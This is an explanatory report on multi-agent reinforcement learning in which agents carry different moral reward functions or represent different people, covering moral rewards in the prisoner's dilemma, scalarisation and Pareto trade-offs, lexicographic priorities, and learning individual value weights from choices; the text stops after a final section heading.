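# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in which each agent holds a different moral value or represents a different person

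## What it means to give each agent its own values

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. According to *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most studies in the field use agents that are all alike. A smaller line of research examines how agents treat one another when they have different moral values or each act for a different person. For example, one agent may be rewarded for the total benefit to everyone and another for following a rule. The more familiar approach is to train a single system on one combined measure of the good, which requires someone to decide how to combine the values before training starts.

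### Learning from reward

In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it receives. The reward is a number produced by a rule called the agent's reward function. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by trying actions and observing the rewards, without being told which action was correct. Because an action that brings a high reward now may lead to a situation where every action brings a low one, many algorithms also estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation.

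Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a game small enough to follow by hand. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma 10,000 times in a row. In each round both choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 2; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. The situation that an agent observes is the pair of moves from the previous round. That makes four situations and two actions, so each agent has eight Q-values to learn. After every round it corrects one of them:

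Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows, and the maximum is the highest Q-value available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and Tennant and colleagues used 0.01. If every Q-value starts at zero and both agents cooperate for a reward of 3, the Q-value for cooperating in that situation rises from 0 to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. Training consists of thousands of these small updates. The agents choose all their actions at random at the start and none by the end. They need the random choices because they have no reliable estimate for an action they haven't tried.

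### Several agents in one world

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple example of a Markov game, the standard model of several agents acting in one changing world. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) defines a Markov game in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent's expected reward depends on the joint policy, which is the combination of all the agents' policies.

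The definition gives each agent a separate reward function but leaves its content open. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can learn from its game reward, which is the points the game pays it, or from a moral reward. For the utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues, the moral reward is the sum of both players' points, which is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 4 when neither does. Cooperating therefore earns this agent one more than defecting, whatever its partner does, so it no longer faces a dilemma even though the game's payoffs are unchanged. A partner that learns only from its own points can defect in every round and collect 4 game points each time, while the utilitarian agent collects 1.

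Both of those agents are doing as well as they can by their own measure. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would earn the agent more while the other agents keep theirs fixed. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. If two agents count only their own points, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, although both would earn more if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player's best choice for itself leaves the group worse off.

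Repeating the game creates more equilibria. Suppose both agents cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated. A defector then gains one point immediately but loses one in every later round, so neither agent has a reason to defect as long as γ is at least 0.5. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily morally good. It can be good for both agents, bad for both, or, as with the utilitarian and its exploiter, good for one at the other's expense.

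### Why learning together is harder than learning alone

An agent that learns alone does so in an environment with fixed rules, but when other agents are learning too, the consequences of its actions shift as their policies change. Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, explains the problem with a neighbourhood that shares a supply of energy. Whether each agent learns under scarcity or plenty depends on how much most of the agents consume. Because the agents keep adapting to one another, a Q-value learned early on may be based on behaviour that the others have since changed.

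Chaput's second chapter, *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, uses a ranking of ways to cope with other agents' changing behaviour from a 2019 survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues. The simplest algorithms ignore the problem, which works surprisingly well in some environments. Others replace old experience with new, or optimise against one particular opponent. More elaborate ones learn a model of how an opponent behaves, and the most elaborate allow for an opponent that is modelling them in turn. Of the 24 approaches that suit worlds with changing states, only two rely solely on the agent's own observations and rewards. The rest need at least the other agents' actions, and seven also need their rewards. Sharing this information is harmless in a board game, but when each agent acts for a household, it gives access to the neighbours' consumption habits, which Chaput thinks may be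 unacceptable or even illegal.

How the other agents learn can matter as much as what they learn from. In simulations from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents that all had a learning rate of 0.2 ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero. Agents with rates drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, a range with the same average, arrived at generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Their payoffs came close to the best the group could reach. This difference came from the learning rates, not from any moral differences between the agents. When an experiment tries only one set of learning parameters, there is therefore reason to be cautious about attributing its outcome to the agents' values.

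Designers must also decide how to credit agents for a shared result. If all the agents receive one team reward, an agent that behaved badly is still rewarded for the good behaviour of the rest, and agents with identical rewards can hardly hold different values. If each is rewarded only for its own contribution, two agents that meet at a narrow bridge may block each other forever, since giving way lowers the reward of the one that does it. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes a compromise, the difference reward, which is the score of the world as it is minus the score it would have had if this agent had not acted. The agent then learns from its own effect on everybody's situation. Chaput used this reward because his agents do not observe their neighbours, whose behaviour reaches them only as a kind of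 noise, as he puts it in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of his thesis.

### What an average loses

The update rule above uses a single number as the reward, so a designer who cares about several values has to combine several rewards into one. This is called scalarisation. The usual method is a weighted sum. A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights.

*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, the sixth chapter of Chaput's thesis, uses a small example to show what is lost when several moral values are combined into one number. An agent can take three actions, each with a Q-value of 0.5, so it may as well choose at random. With a separate Q-value for each of two moral values, the first action scores (0.5, 0.5), the second (1, 0) and the third (0, 1). The first action serves both values moderately, while each of the others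 sacrifices one value to the other, and most people would not choose among them at random. Chaput calls such cases collisions, and every aggregation rule has some. Taking the minimum instead of the average separates the first action, which scores 0.5, from the other two, which score 0, but it still cannot separate the second from the third, or (0.2, 0.2) from (0.2, 0.8).

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front, where any gain for one value or person means a loss for another. All three of Chaput's actions lie on it. Adjusting the weights cannot reach every point of the front, even in quite simple cases. If the action that scores (0.5, 0.5) scored (0.45, 0.45) instead, nothing would dominate it, and it may well be the compromise that people would choose. But its weighted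 score would be 0.45 under any weights that add up to 1, while one of the two extreme actions would always score at least 0.5, so no weighted sum would select it. Weights are also hard to talk about. Chaput doubts that a lay user could say how an agent's behaviour would change if the weights moved from 0.33 and 0.67 to 0.4 and 0.6.

Adding two rewards works the same way whether they represent two moral values or two people. A rule that maximises total reward can produce an efficient group in which some agents lead and others only follow. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to objectives that ignore how the reward is distributed.

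Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids merging values early by giving the agent a vector of rewards, one entry per value. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as the alternative to a scalar reward where values or stakeholders conflict, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise considers the whole set of Pareto-optimal policies to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. The agent still has to act, so the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) must still be made based on somebody's priorities. With a vector, people can make that choice after seeing the trade-off, rather than having an engineer fix it in advance through the weights.

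None of this requires more than one agent, since a single learner can store a vector of Q-values. The reason to use several depends on the job the agents do.

### Three arrangements

One way to represent different people is to give each person a learner and have all the learners act in a shared world. Chaput and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books appointments and has to deal with other users' assistants. They add that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work alongside agents with other ethical preferences, or with none. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) present a thought experiment set after an earthquake, in which separate agents act for a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a logistics company. All four share the goal of delivering medical aid, but the humanitarian agent favours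 need, each government's agent favours its own citizens, and the company's agent favours low costs and its contracts. A single agent could record these differences in a vector, but it could not reproduce the bargaining, or the chance that one party gets the better of another. The main worked system of this kind, a simulated electricity grid with a learner for each household, is described later in the report.

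Another arrangement assigns an agent to each value, and these agents score or steer a separate agent that does the acting. This is meant to keep conflicts visible. Each judging agent scores the actions of learning agents against one moral value, so a person can see that an action scored low for fairness and high for comfort. The conflicts stay visible only while the scores are kept separate. Chaput at first merged his judging agents' scores into one reward, which brought the collisions back, so in his sixth chapter he passes the scores on separately. A related design chooses a single agent's actions by a vote among ethical theories.

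Researchers can also model a society by assigning moral types to a whole population. An agent's moral type is the kind of moral reward it learns from, such as utilitarian, rule-following or equality-seeking. Researchers use these agents to predict what mixed societies do, including who exploits whom, rather than to represent particular people or settle actual conflicts. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that some moral types steer selfish agents towards cooperation. The same approach works without reinforcement learning. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), language-model agents with assigned moral dispositions compete to survive. When agents could see each other's dispositions, those that cared only for kin survived in six of eight runs, and those that cared for everyone survived in four of eight. When dispositions were hidden, the agents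 that cared for everyone survived in all four runs, and the kin-focused agents survived in two. These results can suggest a mechanism, namely that agents who help everyone lose nothing by misjudging others, but there are too few runs to establish how often it operates.

The three purposes require different evidence. A population model succeeds if its predictions also hold in other games and with other learning parameters. An agent that represents somebody succeeds only if that person would recognise its choices as their own, which simulated games cannot show.

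### From judging to learning

The idea of giving agents separate ethics predates the use of learning. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) built agents that use logic to reason about their own conduct and that of others. Each agent has a theory of the good, made up of moral values and rules, and a theory of the right, a ranked list of ethical principles that reconcile morals with desires and abilities. Their demonstration uses characters from Robin Hood. The Robin Hood agent believes that Paul is the only poor person, and concludes that the right act is to give to Paul. Little John, who believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, gives to Peter. The Robin Hood agent judges this act unethical by its own beliefs, but ethical when it substitutes Little John's. A disagreement over facts can therefore look like a disagreement over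 values, and this problem recurs wherever agents see only part of their world.

These agents do not learn. Their designers wrote the values and rules by hand, and their verdicts have no degrees. In 2021 *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* described a system in which judging agents still used symbolic moral rules, while learning agents acquired their behaviour from the resulting judgments. Chaput defended his thesis in October 2022, with Olivier Boissier, a co-author of the 2016 paper, as co-director. The thesis's introduction traces moral diversity to differences between persons, values and situations, and proposes multi-agent systems as a way to represent different persons and encode various moral values. Timon Deschamps's thesis, begun in 2023 with Chaput as co-adviser, examines what can go wrong when the objective is misspecified or when the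 user and the agent have different information.

Chaput acknowledged that his agents represented people only to a limited extent. In *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, he writes that he worked as an "almighty" designer, without discussing the values with users or stakeholders. He held that a real deployment would need that discussion. This gap is common in the field. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews Chaput's framework among others, criticizes several approaches for leaving unclear how their moral values are obtained or formally represented.

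## Writing a moral value as a reward function

A reward function produces a number after every round, so for an agent to learn from a moral value, somebody must decide what earns points and how many. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi drew on three traditions of moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The best-known consequentialist theory is Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which favours whatever brings the greatest total benefit. Deontologists, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, judge an act by whether it follows a moral rule. Virtue ethicists, in the tradition of Aristotle, judge the character behind the act, such as fairness or kindness. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues wrote four moral rewards based on these traditions, and *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* added an antisocial counterpart to each. With the selfish agent, which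 learns only from its game reward, that makes nine types of agent.

### The nine formulas

Let r be the agent's game reward in a round and r′ its partner's. The four prosocial types learn from these moral rewards:

- Utilitarian: r + r′, the total for both players.
- Deontological: −ξ if the agent defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and 0 in every other case.
- Equality: 1 − |r − r′| / (r + r′), which is 1 when both players get the same and 0 when one of them gets everything.
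- Kindness: ξ if the agent cooperates, and 0 if it defects.

The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for a fixed amount, which is 5 in the 2024 study. The equality formula is a two-player version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.

The antisocial types reverse these formulas. The anti-utilitarian agent receives −(r + r′), so its reward is highest when the two players' combined payoff is lowest. The malicious deontological agent receives ξ for the same act that gives the deontological agent −ξ. The inequality agent receives |r − r′| / (r + r′), and the aggression agent receives ξ whenever it defects. Including these types lets researchers examine how robust a population is to malicious members.

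In the 2024 version of the prisoner's dilemma, an exploited cooperator gets 0 instead of the 1 it got in the 2023 version, and mutual defection gives each player 1 instead of 2. The other payoffs are the same. With these payoffs, the nine types receive the following rewards.

| Type | Depends on | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
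| Selfish | outcome | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | outcome | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological, partner cooperated last time | act | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Deontological, partner defected last time | act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | act | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | outcome | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological, partner cooperated last time | act | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
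| Malicious deontological, partner defected last time | act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality | outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression | act | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

### What each reward favours

The utilitarian agent should always cooperate, as it should with the 2023 payoffs. Each act of cooperation by either player now adds 2 to the total instead of 1. Defecting would not help even if the partner responded only to the agent's last move and cooperated only after a defection. The agent would give up 2 points now to gain 2 in the next round, and it would still lose slightly because later rewards count for slightly less.

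The kind agent should always cooperate too, for a simpler reason: its reward ignores the partner altogether.

The equality agent is rewarded only for matching its partner's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, although the game's own reward to each player is three times as high for mutual cooperation. Both players move at once, so the agent has to act on what it expects its partner to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the agent's expected moral reward is p for cooperating and 1 − p for defecting, so it should cooperate when p is above one half and defect when p is below. Two equality agents can therefore defect forever and both still receive the full moral reward.

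The deontological agent has one rule, to cooperate with a partner that has just cooperated. When the partner has just defected, both actions earn 0. Future rewards don't break the tie, because the agent can avoid every later penalty by following the rule. The malicious version can earn reward only from a partner that has just cooperated, so after a defection it may have a reason to bring the partner back to cooperation and then exploit it.

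Tests against fixed opponents, in the appendices to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), broadly support this. Against a program that always defects, the utilitarian and kind agents kept cooperating and the equality agent learned to defect. The deontological agent ended in mutual defection in half of the runs, roughly as expected for an agent with no reason to prefer either move. The equality agent moved at random when its opponent did.

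A reward formula determines which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent learns it. The equality agent's best reply to a utilitarian partner is to cooperate, but after 10,000 rounds it still defected always or every other time in about a fifth of the runs. It cooperated in all of them only when the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for acts

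The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on outcomes, meaning what the two players end up with, while the deontological and kindness rewards depend on acts. Tennant and colleagues also label each reward by its source. They treat the deontological rule as external, a norm of the surrounding society, and equality and kindness as internal, virtues of the agent itself. The utilitarian reward can be either. The source label does not appear in the formulas, so changing it would not change the policy an agent learns.

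Rewards based on outcomes and rewards based on acts require different information. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) train language models with similar rewards in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, and point out that a utilitarian agent must observe or reliably estimate the other player's payoff. The deontological rule needs only a memory of the other player's last move. If the partner is a stranger's program, its moves may be visible when its payoffs are not, so a designer can often implement the deontological rule when a utilitarian reward would require guessing the payoffs.

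Outcome-based rewards also adapt when the game changes. If mutual defection gave everyone the highest payoff, the sum of payoffs would favour defecting, but the kindness reward would still give 5 for cooperating, because it rewards the move labelled "cooperate" whatever its effect. The designer of an act-based reward therefore has to know in advance which acts are kind.

The equality formula has a weakness because it measures the gap between the players relative to their total. When a cooperator is exploited, the score is 0.4 under the 2023 payoffs (1 point against 4) but 0 under the 2024 payoffs (0 against 4). If both players received nothing, the formula would divide zero by zero. Neither game includes that case, but a designer would have to fix the formula before using it in a setting with losses.

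### Size, combination and memory

Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5 so that the signal would be strong and close to the largest payoff in their games. They report that smaller values did not change the overall results in the 2024 study. This offers limited reassurance, because the size of ξ cannot change which policy is best as long as the moral reward replaces the game reward. An agent that learns only from the deontological reward prefers 0 to −5, and it would also prefer 0 to −1. The size of ξ can still affect how learning proceeds.

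The size of the moral reward does matter when the designer adds it to the game reward. In the 2025 paper, one type of agent receives its game reward minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The game is the one in the table, where defecting gains the agent 1 point in a single round, whatever the partner does. The penalty turns that gain into a loss of 2, so the agent does better by following the moral rule. If the payoffs were ten times as large, defecting would gain 10 points and the penalty would still be 3, so the agent would break the rule. The same experiment deducts 6 for any answer that is not one of the two permitted moves, which is twice the penalty for breaking the moral rule. This is sensible for training, but it shows that the sizes of the penalties don't measure moral importance.

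Adding the moral reward to the game reward also has an advantage. The purely deontological agent has no preference when it faces a past defector, and Tennant and colleagues note that, by this reward, defecting against a defector is "just as valid" as cooperating with a cooperator. With the game reward included, the agent would, in a single round, cooperate with a past cooperator and defect against a past defector, as a person might if they felt bound by a rule but otherwise looked after their own interests.

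Two moral rewards can also be added together. The 2023 study included an agent whose reward was β times the equality reward plus (1 − β) times the kindness reward, with kindness scaled to between 0 and 1. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperating earns this agent 0.4β for equality and 1 − β for kindness, while defecting earns it β. The agent should therefore let itself be exploited when β is below 0.625 and defect when β is above it, so a gradual change in the weight produces a sudden change in behaviour. The researchers tried weights in steps of 0.2 and found that only a weight on equality above 0.8 protected the agent from exploitation. With equal weights the agent was practically indistinguishable from a kind one, and above 0.8 it behaved like a pure equality agent, so the mixture never produced intermediate behaviour in this game.

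An agent's memory limits which rules a designer can express. In the 2023 study the agents see both players' last moves; in the 2024 study they see only the partner's when playing the dilemma. Either is enough for a rule about what the partner just did. But under such a rule, a partner that cooperates once after a thousand defections counts as a cooperator, and one that defects once by accident loses the rule's protection. In the 2024 population, the partner's last move may also have been against another agent, so the rule depends on a reputation only one move long. Rules about keeping a promise or forgiving a first offence would require a longer record, and each extra round of memory multiplies the number of situations an agent has to learn about.

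### Thin versions of old theories

An obvious objection is that these formulas oversimplify the theories they are named after. Kant asked whether a person could will the principle behind an act as a law for everyone. The deontological agent has only one rule, conditional cooperation, which requires nothing of it once its partner has defected, whereas many Kantian duties hold towards wrongdoers too. Bentham counted the happiness of everyone an act affects, but the utilitarian agent adds up only the two players' points. Aristotle's virtues are settled dispositions that take judgment to apply, but the kind agent gets 5 points for choosing a particular move, even when this only benefits an exploiter.

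The prisoner's dilemma makes the problem harder to see because it hardly distinguishes the theories. Against a partner that cooperates, all four prosocial rewards are higher for cooperating than for defecting. In the 2023 experiments, the deontological and kind agents produced as much total benefit as the utilitarian agent, whose reward is that total. Two agents with different rewards can learn identical policies in this game, so an observer could not tell which was which, though a virtue ethicist would insist that the motive matters.

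Reinforcement learning may also suit some moral theories better than others. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* observes that maximising future reward fits naturally with consequentialism, and proposes one reward per virtue to represent virtue ethics. It identifies no multi-objective method that addresses deontology directly from a moral perspective. Deontology is also hard to express as a reward, because an agent that minimises its total penalty would break a rule now if doing so let it avoid two equal breaches soon afterwards. Many deontologists hold that one may not do wrong even to do less wrong later. The small prisoner's dilemma never forces this choice, since the agent can always comply, but a larger environment could.

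Some evidence suggests that virtue is the hardest of the three to teach by reward. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains language models on moral dilemmas, reports clear shifts towards utilitarian and deontological reasoning but calls virtue ethics a challenge for further work. That result covers only one training method and text answers, so it doesn't rule out a good reward for virtue.

Tennant and colleagues accept much of the objection. They describe their agents as "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and a starting point for more complex ones, and in the 2024 paper they call their model a stark simplification of reality. They aim to study what happens when agents with different rewards interact, and a short formula helps because a reader can trace a result back to its cause. This is a good reply as long as names like "deontological" are treated only as labels. An experiment in which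 the deontological agent does badly shows the effect of a penalty for one kind of defection, and is hardly evidence against Kant's ethics.

### Giving one reward strict priority

Part of the objection is to using a single number, more than to the thinness of the rules. When a designer adds a moral penalty to a game reward, a large enough game reward can always outweigh the penalty. A lexicographic order avoids this by comparing two options on the most important reward first and using the next reward only if they tie. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) mentions an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill that this form suits many theories that seem to rank acts without measuring how good or bad they are, as Kant's appears to.

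Suppose the agent puts the deontological reward first and uses the game reward only to break ties. If the partner cooperated last time, defecting scores −5 on the deontological reward and cooperating scores 0, so the agent cooperates however large the game payoffs are. If the partner defected last time, both actions score 0, so the agent chooses by the game reward and is no longer indifferent about how to treat defectors.

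*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for learning such a policy. In one of them, the agent keeps a separate set of Q-values for each reward. In every situation, it finds the highest Q-value for the first reward, drops every action whose Q-value is more than a small tolerance below it, and repeats this for the next reward with the remaining actions. The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are never exactly equal. It must be smaller than any real difference between two actions' Q-values to guarantee the right policy, but the designer usually cannot know that difference beforehand. If the tolerance is too large, the agent's loss on each of the two most important rewards is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. With a tolerance of 0.01 and the γ of 0.99 from the 2024 study, the loss on each is at most 1 point,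 or a fifth of one penalty.

This guarantee covers only the agent's final policy, not its conduct during training, when it has to break the rule to discover the penalty. The proof also assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, which is not the case when other agents are learning.

In general, a very large penalty for breaking a moral rule cannot replace a list of numbers in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains this through an axiom called continuity, which is part of the usual argument for maximising a single number. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. When C is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable, however small, no such gamble exists, and the preferences need the list. In a known and fixed environment, though, a single reward may be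 enough. For example, in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, any penalty above 1 is enough to make the agent follow the rule.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses weights in this way to score agents on 98 variants of the trolley problem. In one, a robot can do nothing (five people die), pull a lever (three die) or push a bystander onto the track (only the bystander dies). One norm concerns an act, harming someone by pushing them, and the other concerns an outcome, keeping deaths low. The higher-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower-ranked one a weight of 1. If the rule against pushing ranks higher, pulling the lever scores 0.997 out of 1 and pushing scores 0.004. If the order is reversed, pushing scores 0.80 and pulling the lever scores 0.40. A third norm would need a weight of 20,200, so the weights soon become unwieldy as rankings get longer.

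Training on the game reward minus a weighted moral cost worked better in these environments than methods designed to keep the cost under a limit. In the standard lever problem, agents trained this way scored 0.935, agents that learned only to reach their goal scored 0.037, and agents that moved at random scored 0.297. One scenario that involved self-sacrifice was less informative, because agents that moved at random already scored 0.955, close to the trained agents' 0.996.

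Strict priority has its own drawback when outcomes are uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of driving a car, which always carries some chance of killing someone. An agent that ranked "do not kill" first and took it literally might therefore never drive. A tolerance would let it drive, but only by treating a small risk of death as no risk, which brings back some of the trade-off the ranking was meant to exclude. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic rewards suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

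A ranking also doesn't help when two duties weigh the same, because the method of Rosen and colleagues requires every norm to have a different rank. Nor does it make the rules less simplistic, since a rule about the partner's last move still considers only that move when it is ranked first. Two people who accept both norms in the trolley case may also rank them in opposite orders.

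## Learning people's different values from their choices

Few people could say whether safety matters to them 1.5 or 2 times as much as speed, let alone write their values as a reward function. But they do choose between safe and fast options, and a program can try to infer their values from those choices. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Preference learning starts from a person's answers about which of two options is better and looks for a reward function that scores the preferred options higher.

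Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both techniques because they treat a person's values as two unknowns. A value's grounding is what counts as promoting it in a particular setting, such as burning less fuel for sustainability. A value system is the relative importance a person gives to several values. Two people may disagree about whether a route is sustainable, or agree on that but disagree about how much sustainability matters.

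### One reward per value, one set of weights per person

In their model, every action in every situation has a vector of rewards, one for each value. This vector is the grounding, and everybody shares it. Each person has their own weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The reward of person j for taking action a in situation s is

R_j(s, a) = w_j1 · R_1(s, a) + w_j2 · R_2(s, a) + … + w_jm · R_m(s, a)

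where m is the number of values. This is ordinary scalarisation by a weighted sum, except that each person keeps their own weights, so nobody has to average the people. The sum of R_j over a whole journey is that journey's score for person j, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then find the policy that maximises it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with two car routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it is slower and they care more about efficiency.

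The weights are meaningful only for particular units. If the designer measured time in units half as large, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the same two-to-one weights would favour the city centre, by −9.2 to −9.6. Knowing that a driver considers efficiency twice as important is therefore not enough for the agent to choose a road.

### Three travellers and three questions

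Suppose three people each compare the same three pairs of routes, and all agree on how fast and how safe every route is. Let w be a person's weight on speed and 1 − w their weight on safety. In the first pair, the fast route is 3 points faster and 1 point less safe, so a person should take it if 3w > 1 − w, or w > 0.25. The thresholds for the other two pairs are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Fast route (speed, safety) | Safe route (speed, safety) | Choose fast if | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
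|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 5) | (5, 6) | w > 0.25 | fast | fast | safe |
| 2 | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | w > 0.5 | fast | safe | safe |
| 3 | (7, 4) | (6, 7) | w > 0.75 | fast | safe | safe |

Ana's weight on speed must be above 0.75, Ben's between 0.25 and 0.5, and Chloe's below 0.25. Each answer only narrows the range of possible weights. Ben's answer to a fourth pair, in which the fast route gained 3 points of speed and lost 2 of safety, would show whether his weight is above or below 0.4. Until he answers, an agent acting for him has no basis for choosing between those two routes.

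The bounds also depend on the grounding. If Ben counts danger to cyclists as part of safety, he may see a safety gap of 3 points in the second pair where the table has 1. His choice of the safe route would then show only that his weight on speed is below 0.75. An agent that used the table would overestimate how much he cares about safety, because he means something different by it. If a fourth traveller chose the safe route in the first pair and the fast one in the third, no weight would fit both choices. That person may have made a mistake, may ground the values differently, or may not think in weighted sums.

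### Learning the grounding, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use preference learning to learn the grounding. Inverse reinforcement learning would work poorly here because behaviour mostly reveals the best option. If someone always takes action a when b and c are also available, their behaviour doesn't show whether b is better than c.

Their method compares trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, on one value at a time. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into a degree of preference between 0 and 1:

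preference for A over B = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The formula gives 0.5 if the two scores are equal and about 0.73 if A's score is one point higher. A neural network computes the rewards, and training adjusts the network until the formula reproduces the experts' comparisons.

Most preference learning uses only data on which option is better, but this method also uses data on how much better it is. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows why that matters. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and a person ranks them in that order. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit this ranking, giving totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the third option instead scores (0.3, 0.7), the ranking on each separate value stays the same, so simple comparisons can't distinguish the two groundings (the scores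 assigned to the options). But no weights now fit the person's overall ranking, because putting the first option above the second requires the first weight to be larger, while putting the second above the third requires the second weight to be larger.

Once the grounding is in place, inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes a policy suited to them. It then compares how often the policy and the person take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, and repeats.

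The researchers tested this method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning building acts on two values: professionalism, meaning good practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives even at personal risk. The environment has 1,200 possible situations, and the researchers simulated six weightings of the two values. The other simulation uses a map of 714 road segments from Shanghai, with three values (sustainability, comfort and efficiency) and ten weightings. The method learned the grounding from 10,000 comparisons for each value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the Shanghai one. The researchers compared the results with the true weights and with a version of the method that started from the true grounding, but not with a rival algorithm.

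For the firefighters, the method recovered every weight to within 0.002 and predicted over 99% of each simulated person's preferences between random pairs of trajectories. On the roads, it reproduced every driver's best routes exactly, apart from ties, and predicted at least 95% of preferences between random pairs. The conditions were favourable because the simulated people choose by the same weighted sum that the algorithm assumes, and the algorithm took their habits directly from their policies. With a real person, it would have to estimate those habits from a limited record.

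### The same choices can come from different values

The road simulation also shows that a method can imitate someone's choices perfectly and still get their values wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, and still chose the same routes. On this map, roads that save time tend to save fuel as well, so it is hard to tell from a driver's routes which of the two they care about. This driver's routes had almost the same average scores on all three values as those of another driver who weighted the values equally.

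The error does little harm while the map stays the same, but the learned weights gave the wrong result in about one in twenty comparisons between routes that were not the best. In a city where the fastest roads burned the most fuel, using these weights could send this driver on a detour to save fuel, which the driver does not care about.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. It helps to ask users questions that force a trade-off between the two values, such as a choice between a fast route that uses more fuel and a slow one that uses less. Another option, described in a later section, is to let users choose between actions when their values conflict instead of inferring weights.

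The presence of other agents can also make it harder to infer an agent's values from its choices. Drivers on the Shanghai map don't slow each other down, because the roads have unlimited capacity. But in a Markov game, a selfish player may cooperate only because its partner punishes defection, and its moves would then look just like a kind player's.

### Sorting a society into groups

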